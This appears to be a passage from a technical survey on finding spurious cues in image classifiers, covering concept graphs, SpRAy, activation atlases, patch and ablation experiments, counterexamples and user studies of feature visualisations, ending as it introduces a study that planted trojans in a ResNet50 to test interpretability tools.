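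Suppose the concepts for "espresso" are coffee, foam and handle, and their contributions in three photographs are (6, 1, 1), (5, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 5). The first two photographs are close together in the graph and the third is farther away, even if all three show the same white cup. The graph groups photographs by their evidence for the class, which can differ between pictures that look alike.

A ResNet50 recognised "espresso" mainly by the coffee in the cup. Its other strategies relied on foam and bubbles, latte art, transparent cups with foam and black liquid, and the cup's handle. For "zucchini", its strategies relied on a zucchini in a vegetable garden, the flower, slices, the spotted skin and a stack of zucchini. A single generated image of a zucchini would probably not show all five.

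Each concept has a prevalence, which is the share of photographs in which it contributes more than any other concept, and a reliability, which is the network's accuracy on those photographs. For "lemon", the texture of the peel contributed most in 90% of the photographs. A pile of round yellow objects contributed most in a few, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly.

The graph also suggests explanations for mistakes. The network had labelled an orange as a lemon, apparently because of the peel. It had also labelled a cathedral roof as a lemon, apparently because the roof was shaped like a lemon wedge. If these explanations are right, smoothing the orange's peel should remove the label, but changing the roof's colour should not.

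Prevalence is a natural but rough first estimate of the share p, because a photograph with contributions of 5.1 from peel and 5.0 from shape counts entirely towards peel. The concepts also reproduce the activations imperfectly. For a ResNet50, the relative error averaged 0.57 over ten classes, so the network may use a cue that is missing from the graph. However, the concepts changed little when the researchers extracted them from different subsets of the photographs.

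The *LENS Project* website applies these methods to all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a ResNet50. It lists the ten most important concepts for each class, each with a generated image. Clicking an image brings up crops of photographs that activate the concept. An importance of 30% means that the concept supplies 30% of the logits summed over all the images the network assigns to the class. This figure could reflect very different strategies, since the concept might contribute 30% of the logit in every photograph, or the whole logit in some photographs and nothing in the rest.

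The website's remark on the espresso handle is "a bias". The importance score supports the claim that the handle adds to the espresso logit, which rules out the possibility that the viewer only imagined a handle in the picture. The remark is fair if the classifier also labels other objects with handles, such as a mug of tea, as "espresso". Some of the site's 10,000 entries will look odd by chance, as some attribution maps do.

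A class can also be divided by starting from its photographs instead of from concepts. *Unpacking "Baby"* (Santos, dos Santos and Murai, 2025) clusters the photographs of a class by their activations, puts four photographs from two clusters into one mosaic and computes its Grad-CAM map. If the photographs from one cluster receive 30 units of attribution and those from the other 10, the first cluster has a dominance of 30/40 = 0.75, and the paper averages this over 25 mosaics. Clusters with low dominance tended to have far fewer counterparts in the training set. Low dominance indicates which photographs are least typical of the class for the network. These photographs are a good place to look for a feature F, though the method doesn't identify one itself.

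### Sorting the attribution maps

An older method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), clusters the attribution maps themselves. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it.

SpRAy starts by using layer-wise relevance propagation to make an attribution map for every photograph of a class. This method passes the output score back through the network, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a score of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output score.

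The method then shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which links maps that resemble each other and calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If the maps form four almost separate groups, the first four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, so the position of the jump suggests how many strategies there are. A person then looks at the photographs and maps in each group and decides what the strategies are.

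Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. It used four strategies, each corresponding to a group of maps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding scene, and the remaining two highlighted a tag in the corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of that class.

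This led to a quantified hypothesis, which the researchers tested by removing and adding the tag. Cutting it out of horse photographs considerably weakened the model's decision. Adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The output of a neural network trained for the same task barely changed when the tag was removed, and its maps highlighted the horse and rider. Both models could have learned the shortcut from the data, but only the first relied on it.

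The neural network had a different shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted the padding. The researchers had already gone through the maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed it. When they changed how they padded the images, the network's output changed strongly.

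The tag produced two groups of maps, one for portrait and one for landscape photographs, presumably because it ends up in a different place in each when SpRAy shrinks the maps to the same shape. SpRAy works well for cues with a fixed position, like a corner tag or a padded edge. A cue that can appear anywhere leaves maps with little in common, and the strategic cluster graph should handle it better. SpRAy also cannot separate two strategies that use the same region, such as relying on the colour or the texture of a bird's head. Generating images for the features behind each group could help tell them apart.

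Researchers still use the method. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three linked programs that compute the maps, cluster them and display the results in a browser. An extension of SpRAy ranks the classes to show which to inspect first. The paper's example repeats the clustering for every number of groups from 2 to 20, so the number of strategies is partly the user's choice.

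### A basketball without a ball

A list of concepts amounts to a hypothesis that these patterns together are enough for the classifier to assign the class. Herdt and Otero Baguer test this by stacking crops from other classes into one image. In a revised version of their paper, they used four crops per class instead of six, and the ResNet50 gave the combined image the intended label for 911 of the 1,000 classes.

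When the network classified the four crops for "basketball" one at a time, it labelled them "jack-o'-lantern", "horizontal bar" and, twice, "volleyball". It classified the combined image as a basketball with a probability of 0.96. With only two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a sports hall floor, the probability was still 0.87. Herdt and Otero Baguer call this a bias because those two together should not count as a basketball.

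The result is close to a finished hypothesis, but it concerns only what is sufficient, so it does not show that the network would miss a basketball on a lawn. The hypothesis should also be about the jersey and floor together, because the network labelled each crop "volleyball" when shown it alone.

The paper also shows that a striking pattern can have a small effect. The crops for the Alaskan malamute were too similar to those for the Siberian husky to explain anything, so Herdt and Otero Baguer looked for patterns that separate the two breeds. They trained a linear classifier on the activations that had contributed to each class and extracted four patterns on the malamute's side, three of which showed grass.

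To test this, they pasted a patch of grass into the corner of 128 photographs that the network had labelled as huskies. A black patch served as the comparison:

| Change to the photograph | Average husky probability | Average malamute probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass patch | 0.117 | 0.100 |

Grass shifts the network's output towards malamute, as predicted, but husky still scores higher on average. Although grass dominated the pictures, it is a weak cue among several in this network. A crop of a tail had a larger effect, bringing malamute almost level with husky, at 0.155 against 0.162.

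### Descriptions from probabilities alone

All these methods need the network's internal values, which companies that sell access to a classifier may not provide. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for descriptions of a class using only the output probabilities.

The search starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the chosen class. UNBOX compares this probability with a running average of earlier values. If the average is 0.002 and the new picture gets 0.005, the trend is upwards, but the probability is still below a threshold of 0.01. UNBOX looks up these two findings in a table to get a short instruction. One language model turns the instruction into suggestions, and a second one rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The loop ends when the classifier has predicted the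 class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 steps, which take more than four hours at about 15 seconds each.

UNBOX also splits successful prompts into single words, generates a picture for each word and keeps the five words with the highest probabilities. This partly guards against words that contribute nothing to the prompt.

For a ResNet50, water, waves and sea animals often activated "snorkel" even when there was no snorkel in the picture. In a vision transformer, scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. Straight lines activated "horizontal bar", and Grad-CAM maps of these pictures often highlighted the edge of an unrelated object. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset where the answer was known in advance because researchers had pasted most water birds onto water backgrounds and most land birds onto land backgrounds. UNBOX, combined with a model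 that describes images, identified "water" for the water birds and "branch" for the land birds.

The broader evaluation is harder to interpret. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how close the five words were in meaning to the class name for 30 ImageNet classes. On the vision transformer, UNBOX scored 0.49 and the best of three competing methods scored 0.40, although all three had access to the network's weights. On the ResNet50, one competitor scored 0.77 and UNBOX scored 0.64. But a method loses points for correctly reporting "typing" for "space bar", as the researchers note. A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the network relies on a shortcut.

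UNBOX maximises a probability, so its pictures may score highly partly because they contain little evidence for other classes. It can also miss cues that are hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", whose photographs are full of dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes. Changing the wording barely affected the probability, and the search had no clear direction.

### Rare cues with large weights

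Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to find spurious cues automatically in vision transformers. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers that process each patch separately after attention. Like a sparse autoencoder, it finds sparse features, but its weights also show how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in a later one. The resulting diagram of features and connections is called a concept circuit.

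For each class, the method finds the feature with the most influence on the logit and then the features that feed into it. It compares the weight of each connection with how often the two features are active together in photographs of the class. A feature with a large weight that is often active counts as a proper cue. One that is often active but has a small weight is probably common to many classes. A feature with a large weight that is rarely active is a candidate for a spurious cue. In a ViT-B/16, this procedure picked out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had found by other means.

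A rare but influential feature is not always spurious. The flower of a zucchini appears in few photographs of the class, yet it belongs to the plant. The opposite mistake, treating a spurious feature as a proper cue, seems more serious. If nearly every photograph of a dumbbell contains an arm, the arm is both common and influential, so the method would classify it as a proper cue. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues add photographs from two other datasets, which helps only if those contain dumbbells without arms.

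Chen and colleagues point out that features can interfere with each other, which produces large weights between features that are hardly ever active together. A spurious cue would produce much the same pattern. They correct for interference by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together across the data. To check this correction, they switched off the ten features with the largest corrected weights for each of 50 classes. The accuracy of a supervised transformer fell from 0.70 to 0.44, compared with 0.66 when they switched off random features. This is good evidence that the main connections matter, but it does not test the rare ones that mark a cue as spurious, so graffiti and bird feeders are still candidates for an experiment. The circuits also mostly leave out what attention does.

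### Picture, examples or sentence

Researchers can present the same feature as a generated image, a set of natural examples or a sentence. A generated image can show a curve or texture that has no name, or a pattern that no single photograph contains. But it does not show how often the feature occurs, and some of its content comes from the prior.

Natural examples show the feature in real images, along with its usual surroundings, so they give a first impression of whether the jersey appears with a player or hangs in a shop. However, they include more than the feature. Herdt and Otero Baguer ask whether, if all the crops show a dog's head, the pattern stands for the whole head or only for the nose or the eyes. As with the bird on the branch, a generated image may help to settle this.

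Of the three, only the sentence can be false. It also applies to photographs that nobody has looked at yet, so anyone can go through a new set, mark those with a numbered jersey and compare their basketball logits with the rest. But the wording may not match what the network detects. "Numbered jersey" includes cycling jerseys and excludes a plain vest in team colours, and the crops don't show whether the network does the same. The howler monkey example shows that some features may be impossible to describe adequately in a sentence. For those, a researcher can define F by the feature's activation and state the hypothesis in numbers, but can then no longer check by eye whether a photograph contains F.

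## Testing the hypothesis by changing the image or the network

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used generated images to form a few hypotheses, then tested them on thousands of photographs. They studied GoogLeNet, starting with a map of what one of its layers detects across a whole dataset.

### From an atlas to a pasted baseball

To build this map, an activation atlas, they ran one million training photographs through the network. For each photograph, they kept a list of the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position. They used UMAP to arrange the million lists on a plane, with similar ones close together. They then laid a grid over the plane, averaged the lists in each cell and generated an image for each average. Across the atlas of a middle layer, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs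 and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water.

Generating an image for an average v takes some care. If h is the list of activations that the image produces, maximising the product h · v can favour an image that drives one channel very high and neglects the others. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to the angle between the two lists:

(h · v) · cos(h, v)ⁿ

For v = (1, 1), an image with h = (10, 0) has a dot product of 10, and one with h = (4, 4) has a dot product of 8. With n = 2, the first scores 10 · 0.5 = 5 and the second scores 8 · 1 = 8, so the image that contains both features in the right proportion now scores higher.

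A class atlas keeps only the activations that contribute to one class, with contribution measured as activation times gradient. One filter keeps an activation if it supports that class more than any other. For "snorkel", this leaves the ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. This filter can remove fish, which may contribute to "snorkel" but support another class more strongly, so the researchers also used a filter based on the size of the contribution.

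To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the generated images horizontally by the difference between their contributions to the two logits, and vertically by similarity. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", clear tubes appeared on the snorkel side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic appeared on the other. The activations behind the metallic image also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They suspected that the network used the same detectors for parts of a locomotive and for a diver's air tank. To test this, they took a snorkelling photograph and added a picture of a similar object, which pushed the classification towards "scuba diver".

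When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a feature that looked like a baseball. It seemed to respond both to the red stitching on the ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

Carter (2019) called this a hint of a shortcut when announcing the work on Google's research blog, but it differs from the copyright tag on the horse photographs. Shark photographs presumably contain no baseballs, so the network can't have learned that baseballs predict sharks. It learned to use the mouth, a reasonable cue, but its detector is too crude to exclude a baseball's stitching, and cleaning the shark photographs would not fix that.

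The comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" showed noodles on the wok side but closer to the centre, which implies a weaker effect. A patch of noodles was less effective at lowering the original classification. This supports the method more strongly than another success would have, because the atlas had indicated the size of the effect as well as its direction.

### How much the patches prove

The researchers then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the label of about 2 in 5 images to the target class. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image, the rate rose to about 1 in 2. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the effect did not come merely from covering evidence for the original class.

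They acknowledged that not every comparison of classes reveals such a patch, that many images in an atlas may have no effect when pasted, and that they tested only one network. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a classifier work far more reliably. The success rate of 2 in 5 therefore applies to patches for a few promising comparisons, and doesn't measure how often a guess based on an atlas is right.

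Choosing the best corner also raises the success rate by itself. Suppose a patch has an independent 0.1 probability of flipping the label in each corner. The chance that it works in at least one corner is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. For a fair comparison, the noise patch should have the same choice of corners and sizes.

Noise is also a limited control because it accounts for the covered pixels but not for the baseball being a round, solid object with a clean edge. If an orange of the same size also changed the label from whale to shark, the stitching would have little to do with the change. The patch may have changed the label by raising the shark logit, lowering the whale logit or both, so an experiment should record both logits.

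### Adding a cue and removing it

Even with perfect controls, the baseball experiment can show only that adding the cue raises the score. Testing whether the network relies on the cue in ordinary photographs requires removing it from them. Since ordinary shark photographs contain no baseball, the matching experiment is to paint out the teeth and the inside of the mouth and measure how far the shark logit falls.

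The two experiments can give very different answers. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a classifier trained to detect tennis rackets on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators had outlined the objects. Hiding the people in photographs that also showed a racket changed the racket prediction 63% of the time. In unedited photographs, the classifier detected 86.6% of the rackets that appeared with people and 41.2% of those that appeared without them, a gap of 45.4 points. In photographs without rackets, accuracy differed by only 0.5 points depending on whether a person was present.

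Someone who tested this classifier by adding people to empty scenes would therefore have found almost no effect. A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose a racket shape adds 3 to the score, a person adds 2, and the classifier reports a racket at 4 or above. Neither is enough alone, but together they score 5. Removing the person from an image with both changes the answer, while adding a person to an empty scene does not.

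An attribution map can miss something the model relies on. In one photograph, the saliency map suggested that the model did not rely on the person to detect the racket, but the model no longer detected the racket after Plumb and colleagues removed the person from the image.

Removing a cue can also fail to show that the network uses it. When one wheel of the car was covered, the other wheel was enough for the full score.

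One can test a cue on its own, without pasting anything, by finding photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They broke each class logit down into a sum of components and generated an image for each of the most important ones. They used a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because their simple search would have produced meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

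One generated image for "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder was visible in 15% of the class's training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. The researchers then looked for web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled their examples "hummingbird". Some of these examples showed bees on the feeder and still received that label, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

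Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger the class on its own. One person spent about 45 seconds per class looking for suspicious components, and after a second person checked them, there were 322 in 233 classes. Because the photographs are real, a pasted edge can't explain the result. But the researchers used the same components to find the photographs, which favours pictures with a strong response. The examples prove that a feeder can be enough to trigger the class, but not what share of all feeder photographs the network would mislabel.

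Pasting gives more control over the rest of the picture. In the 2021 paper *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, people first identified a suspicious pattern for a class. The paper describes collecting examples of the pattern from search engines, marking a suitable region in photographs of other classes and blending it in there. The background stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the pattern or from the way it was blended in.

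### Removing part of the picture

As in the occlusion checks, whatever fills the gap can affect the score. A uniform fill can change a region's brightness as well as its content. Inpainting, which fills the region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings, mostly avoids this. Sharma instead blurred the grid cell where an aircraft feature was most active, along with the neighbouring cells, to avoid sharp artificial edges. For comparison, Sharma also blurred random regions of the same photograph.

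A vision transformer allows a cleaner kind of removal, because it also accepts an incomplete set of patches. A researcher can therefore drop a patch without replacing it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, did this for each of the 196 patches of an image in turn and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct class:

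Δ_k = P_c(all patches) − P_c(all patches except k)

They then compared the most influential patch outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object with the most influential one inside it:

M = max(Δ_k outside the box) / max(Δ_k inside the box)

If removing one background patch lowers the probability by 0.10, and removing any single object patch lowers it by at most 0.02, M is 5. A transformer trained on labels averaged about that for "space bar" on images that all the tested models classified correctly. M was also high for "puck" and "ping-pong ball". These objects are tiny in most photographs, and the models often relied on the people or the setting around them.

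Kang and colleagues compared three transformers with the same architecture. On correctly classified images, M averaged 0.64 for the transformer trained on labels and 0.68 for one that had first learned to fill in missing parts of images. It averaged 0.35 for DINO, which had first learned without labels by a different method. How a network is trained therefore affects how much it relies on the surroundings, so a hypothesis confirmed on one network needs to be tested again on another.

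In some images, the most influential patches covered a watermark. This is stronger evidence than the highlighted watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment, because here the output changed when the watermark patch disappeared.

M is a ratio, however, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Falls of 0.001 and 0.0002 also give an M of 5. The box is also only a rough guide to what belongs to the class. It enclosed a few plants in one photograph of rapeseed and the whole field in another. As with the car's wheels, it helps to drop suspicious patches together as well as one at a time.

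### Switching off a feature inside the network

Editing a photograph nearly always changes more than the intended cue. Ablation instead switches off the feature in the network and leaves the photograph unchanged, which directly tests whether the output depends on that feature.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports such a test on seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features. The researchers traced the "freight car" logit for a single photograph back through features found by sparse autoencoders. The final "freight car" feature drew on three earlier ones, for containers, wheels and graffiti. They switched off the spurious feature for each class, which for "freight car" was graffiti.

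They measured the result with photographs like those of Neuhaus and colleagues, which show only the spurious feature. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a real freight car gets a higher freight-car score than a picture with graffiti and no freight car. The table gives its average over the classes:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature per class switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
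| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Neuhaus and colleagues proposed the correction SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class logit whenever that contribution is positive. If a feeder contributes 4 to a hummingbird logit of 9, the corrected logit is 5. SpuFix needs all the training photographs of a class, while the ablation began with a single photograph per class and achieved about four-fifths of the improvement.

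The increase in AUC is good evidence that the chosen features caused much of the spurious effect. The stable overall accuracy does not rule out a large drop on the seven classes. They make up only 0.7% of the ImageNet validation set, so accuracy on them could fall by 14 points while the overall figure fell by 0.1. The accuracy for freight cars alone would show whether the network still recognises them without the graffiti feature.

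An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the network does not use the cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head, one of the parallel units that exchange information between patches, which attended to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. When the researchers removed the annotations by inpainting, the head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of 200 images. Yet switching off the head in a classifier of chest diseases affected images with annotations no differently from normal ones (p = 0.340), and a second classifier gave the same result.

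The diagnoses may not have depended on the annotations, or other heads may have carried the same information, so that switching off one head would change little. Comparing the diagnoses before and after inpainting would help to decide between these explanations, because inpainting removes the annotation for every head at once.

An ablation can also come too late in the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, took pairs of images that were the same except for one cue, such as the water behind a bird. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the class logit by a minimum amount, so they knew that the network used it. Then they ran the original image and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue. They measured how much of the effect this removed:

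W = (S_original − S_replaced) / (S_original − S_without cue)

Suppose the logit is 10 with the cue and 6 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer gives 6.4, W is 3.6/4 = 0.9, and nearly all the effect is gone. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 9.6, W is 0.1.

W eventually fell to a low value and stayed there in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network. This typically happened about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other positions, so removing it from its original position was no longer enough. Switching off activations in the highlighted region of a late layer may therefore have no effect even if the classifier relies heavily on what is there. It makes sense to repeat the ablation at several layers and compare it with removing the cue from the image.

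With a sparse autoencoder, one can subtract the feature's contribution at every position, which deals with the spread across the image. But the result still depends on the autoencoder, so the earlier advice to train a second one also applies. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes switching off the matching feature in the second autoencoder and checking whether the network's output changes in the same way. This check is stricter because a feature can reappear in the second autoencoder with similar pictures and still fail it.

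### Counterexamples and cues that heat maps miss

The methods so far only work if the investigator already suspects a particular cue, such as graffiti or a person. A generated counterexample can suggest one. To make it, a computer alters a photograph until the classifier changes its label, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. A person then compares the altered photograph with the original to see whether the alteration concerns what defines the class. If it doesn't, the network relies on a spurious cue.

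Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that attribution maps can miss a cue with no place of its own in the picture, such as the size of an object or the colour profile of the image. One of their datasets contains microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier has to distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones, which depends on the layers of cells around the egg. But growing follicles are usually larger as well:

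| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule based only on follicle size would classify 1,235 of the 1,507 images (82%) correctly. Its attribution map would probably highlight the follicle, but so would the map of a classifier that counted cells. The counterexamples revealed the difference, because the generator changed the original classifier's label by making the follicle larger or smaller.

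Bender and colleagues also used the counterexamples to correct the classifier. When a counterexample changed only the size, they gave it the original image's label, added it to the training data and retrained the network. Average accuracy across the four groups in the table rose from 65.9% to 83.9%, and new counterexamples then changed the cells inside the follicle. The method also raised the average from 55.3% to 78.7% on tissue slides where the hospital's scanner and staining had affected the appearance of the whole image.

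As a control, they replaced the judge with one that accepted or rejected counterexamples at random. On a simple artificial dataset, the classifier then did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the judgements and not just from more images. But in most of the experiments the judge was a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation, and anyone who had such a network would have little need to correct the first one.

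The choice of generator matters too. In the artificial dataset, the correct label depended on the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness usually matched it. Accuracy stayed at 51.1% with one generator but reached 94.5% with the one Bender and colleagues chose. A generator that tends to make small changes may never alter the background, and anyone studying its counterexamples would then miss that cue.

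Something missing from the photograph can also be a cue. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-lesion classifier on a dataset in which every photograph of a benign lesion contained a colourful patch and no photograph of a malignant one did. They then trained another version with a penalty whenever the patch contributed to the "benign" output. This version was right for 77% of photographs without patches, but when the researchers added patches to photographs of malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Extending the penalty to the "malignant" output raised the 17% to 43%.

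In the version with only the first penalty, removing the patches from benign photographs also exposed the problem, reducing accuracy on them from 96% to 66%. Adding patches to malignant photographs exposed it more clearly, reducing accuracy from 88% to 17%. Generating an image to minimise the "malignant" output can produce a picture of the missing patch, which would not appear in an attribution map of an ordinary malignant photograph or in an image generated to maximise that output.

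Hesse and colleagues tested this idea on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They took the 100 photographs that activated a channel most strongly and pasted a patch into a random corner of each. In a ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. They also argue that many counterexamples cannot show whether a label changed because one feature disappeared or because another appeared. If a generator turns one breed's snout into another's, for example, both changes happen at once. Pasting the new snout in a corner while leaving the old one in place would help to separate their effects.

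### A protocol

In the baseball example, the hypothesis is that stitching and teeth activate the same feature, and that this feature raises the logit for "great white shark". Before editing any photographs, the researcher should write down numerical predictions in the form already described for the dumbbell. One might be that adding a baseball to photographs of grey whales raises the shark logit by at least 2 in at least half of them. Another might be that painting out the open mouth in shark photographs that show one lowers the logit by at least 1 in at least 30% of them.

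The test should use new photographs. A researcher who tries several balls, sizes and corners should choose the best combination on one set of images, then test it unchanged on a second set that was not used to build the atlas. Otherwise the result will partly reflect how well the combination happened to suit the images used to choose it.

Each edit needs a control that differs in as little as possible. For the baseball, this could be a plain white ball of the same size in the same corner. Other classes matter as well, since the ball may raise the logits of all sharks or of everything that lives in the sea. The invented results below give the average change in each logit when someone pastes a patch onto photographs of grey whales:

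| Patch | Great white shark | Tiger shark | Grey whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | +3.0 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Plain white ball | +0.7 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Noise | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

The stitching accounts for 3.0 − 0.7 = 2.3 of the increase, and the effect is largely specific to the great white shark. The whale logit falls by about the same amount with every patch, so the fall comes from covering part of the picture. Reporting only the share of changed labels would hide all of this.

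The share of photographs should come with a confidence interval. If the shark logit rises by at least 2 in 110 of 200 photographs, the estimate is 55%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 62%. The prediction of "at least half" may well be right, but 200 photographs are too few to be sure.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates much of this process. A language-model agent proposes a cue, edits or generates images to test it, and states a conclusion. A separate copy of the language model then writes prompts for new images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. In one case, the agent concluded that a vision model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. The new images scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear, whatever the setting, so the agent had to revise its conclusion.

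Li and colleagues also built models that depended on two known attributes, such as a bench detector that responded to wooden benches or to benches on a beach. When a model needed both attributes, the agent identified both in four out of five cases. When either was enough, it identified both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped once it had found an attribute that worked. People can easily make the same mistake. Removing a confirmed cue from the photographs and checking what still keeps the score high can reveal a second one.

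## How often people and tools reach the right explanation

To measure how often people explain a network correctly, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. For a single channel, they can get the answer by calculating how strongly any photograph activates the channel. For a whole class, they can build a fault into the network and see whether other people find it.

### Predicting a channel's response

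Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict what activates channels in GoogLeNet. Ten participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and picked the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

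Participants were right in 82% (±4 points) of trials with images from the 2017 method and 92% (±2 points) with natural examples, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. With natural examples, they also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident in them.

A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with scores of 91% for photographs and 72% for generated images. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, the scores fell to 73% for a photograph and 64% for a generated image.

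The task favours natural examples. With the bird on the branch, someone who believes that the channel detects branches will still pick the right photograph most of the time, so a high score does not show that people know what activates the channel.

People can also succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the channel's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because the least activating references let them rule out one of the photographs. An earlier comparison had scored the same two networks at 83% and 80%. Relative to these baselines, the transformer does better, with a gain of about 26 points against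 the ResNet-50's 23. Nobody has run this control on Borowski and colleagues' channels as part of that comparison, so the size of any correction to the 82% is unknown, but some of it may also come from elimination.

### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Generated images are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation better. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more, so chance was again 50%.

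Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. Two of the researchers also did every condition, as experts:

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 67% | 69% |
| Natural examples | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Natural examples, blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The margins are 3 to 5 points, and the paper's abstract gives the first figure as 68%. All four kinds of reference image were better than none, but the differences among the four were not significant. Showing generated and natural images together brought no further improvement.

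People scored above chance without references (60%) because they could guess that a channel responds to the main object. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the more uniform area. Generated images removed at most a fifth of the errors people made without them.

Participants who saw generated images also disagreed more, so two people can easily form different hypotheses from the same images. Agreement between pairs of participants averaged 0.14 with generated images and 0.33 with natural examples, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

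Neither experiment measures how often a hypothesis about a whole class is right. The participants dealt with one channel at a time and never had to name a feature. A class hypothesis usually rests on several channels, and the researcher must also choose the right ones. If a researcher has an independent 80% chance of reading each of three channels correctly, all three readings will be right only about half the time. But a researcher can also generate more images, consult attribution maps and test the hypothesis, which the participants could not do. The experiments do show that generated images are a weak basis for predicting which part of a photograph matters, and that natural examples are at least as good.

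### Twelve planted faults

The experiment in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) was closer to the situation of someone investigating a class. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50, which are faults that each make the network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger appears.

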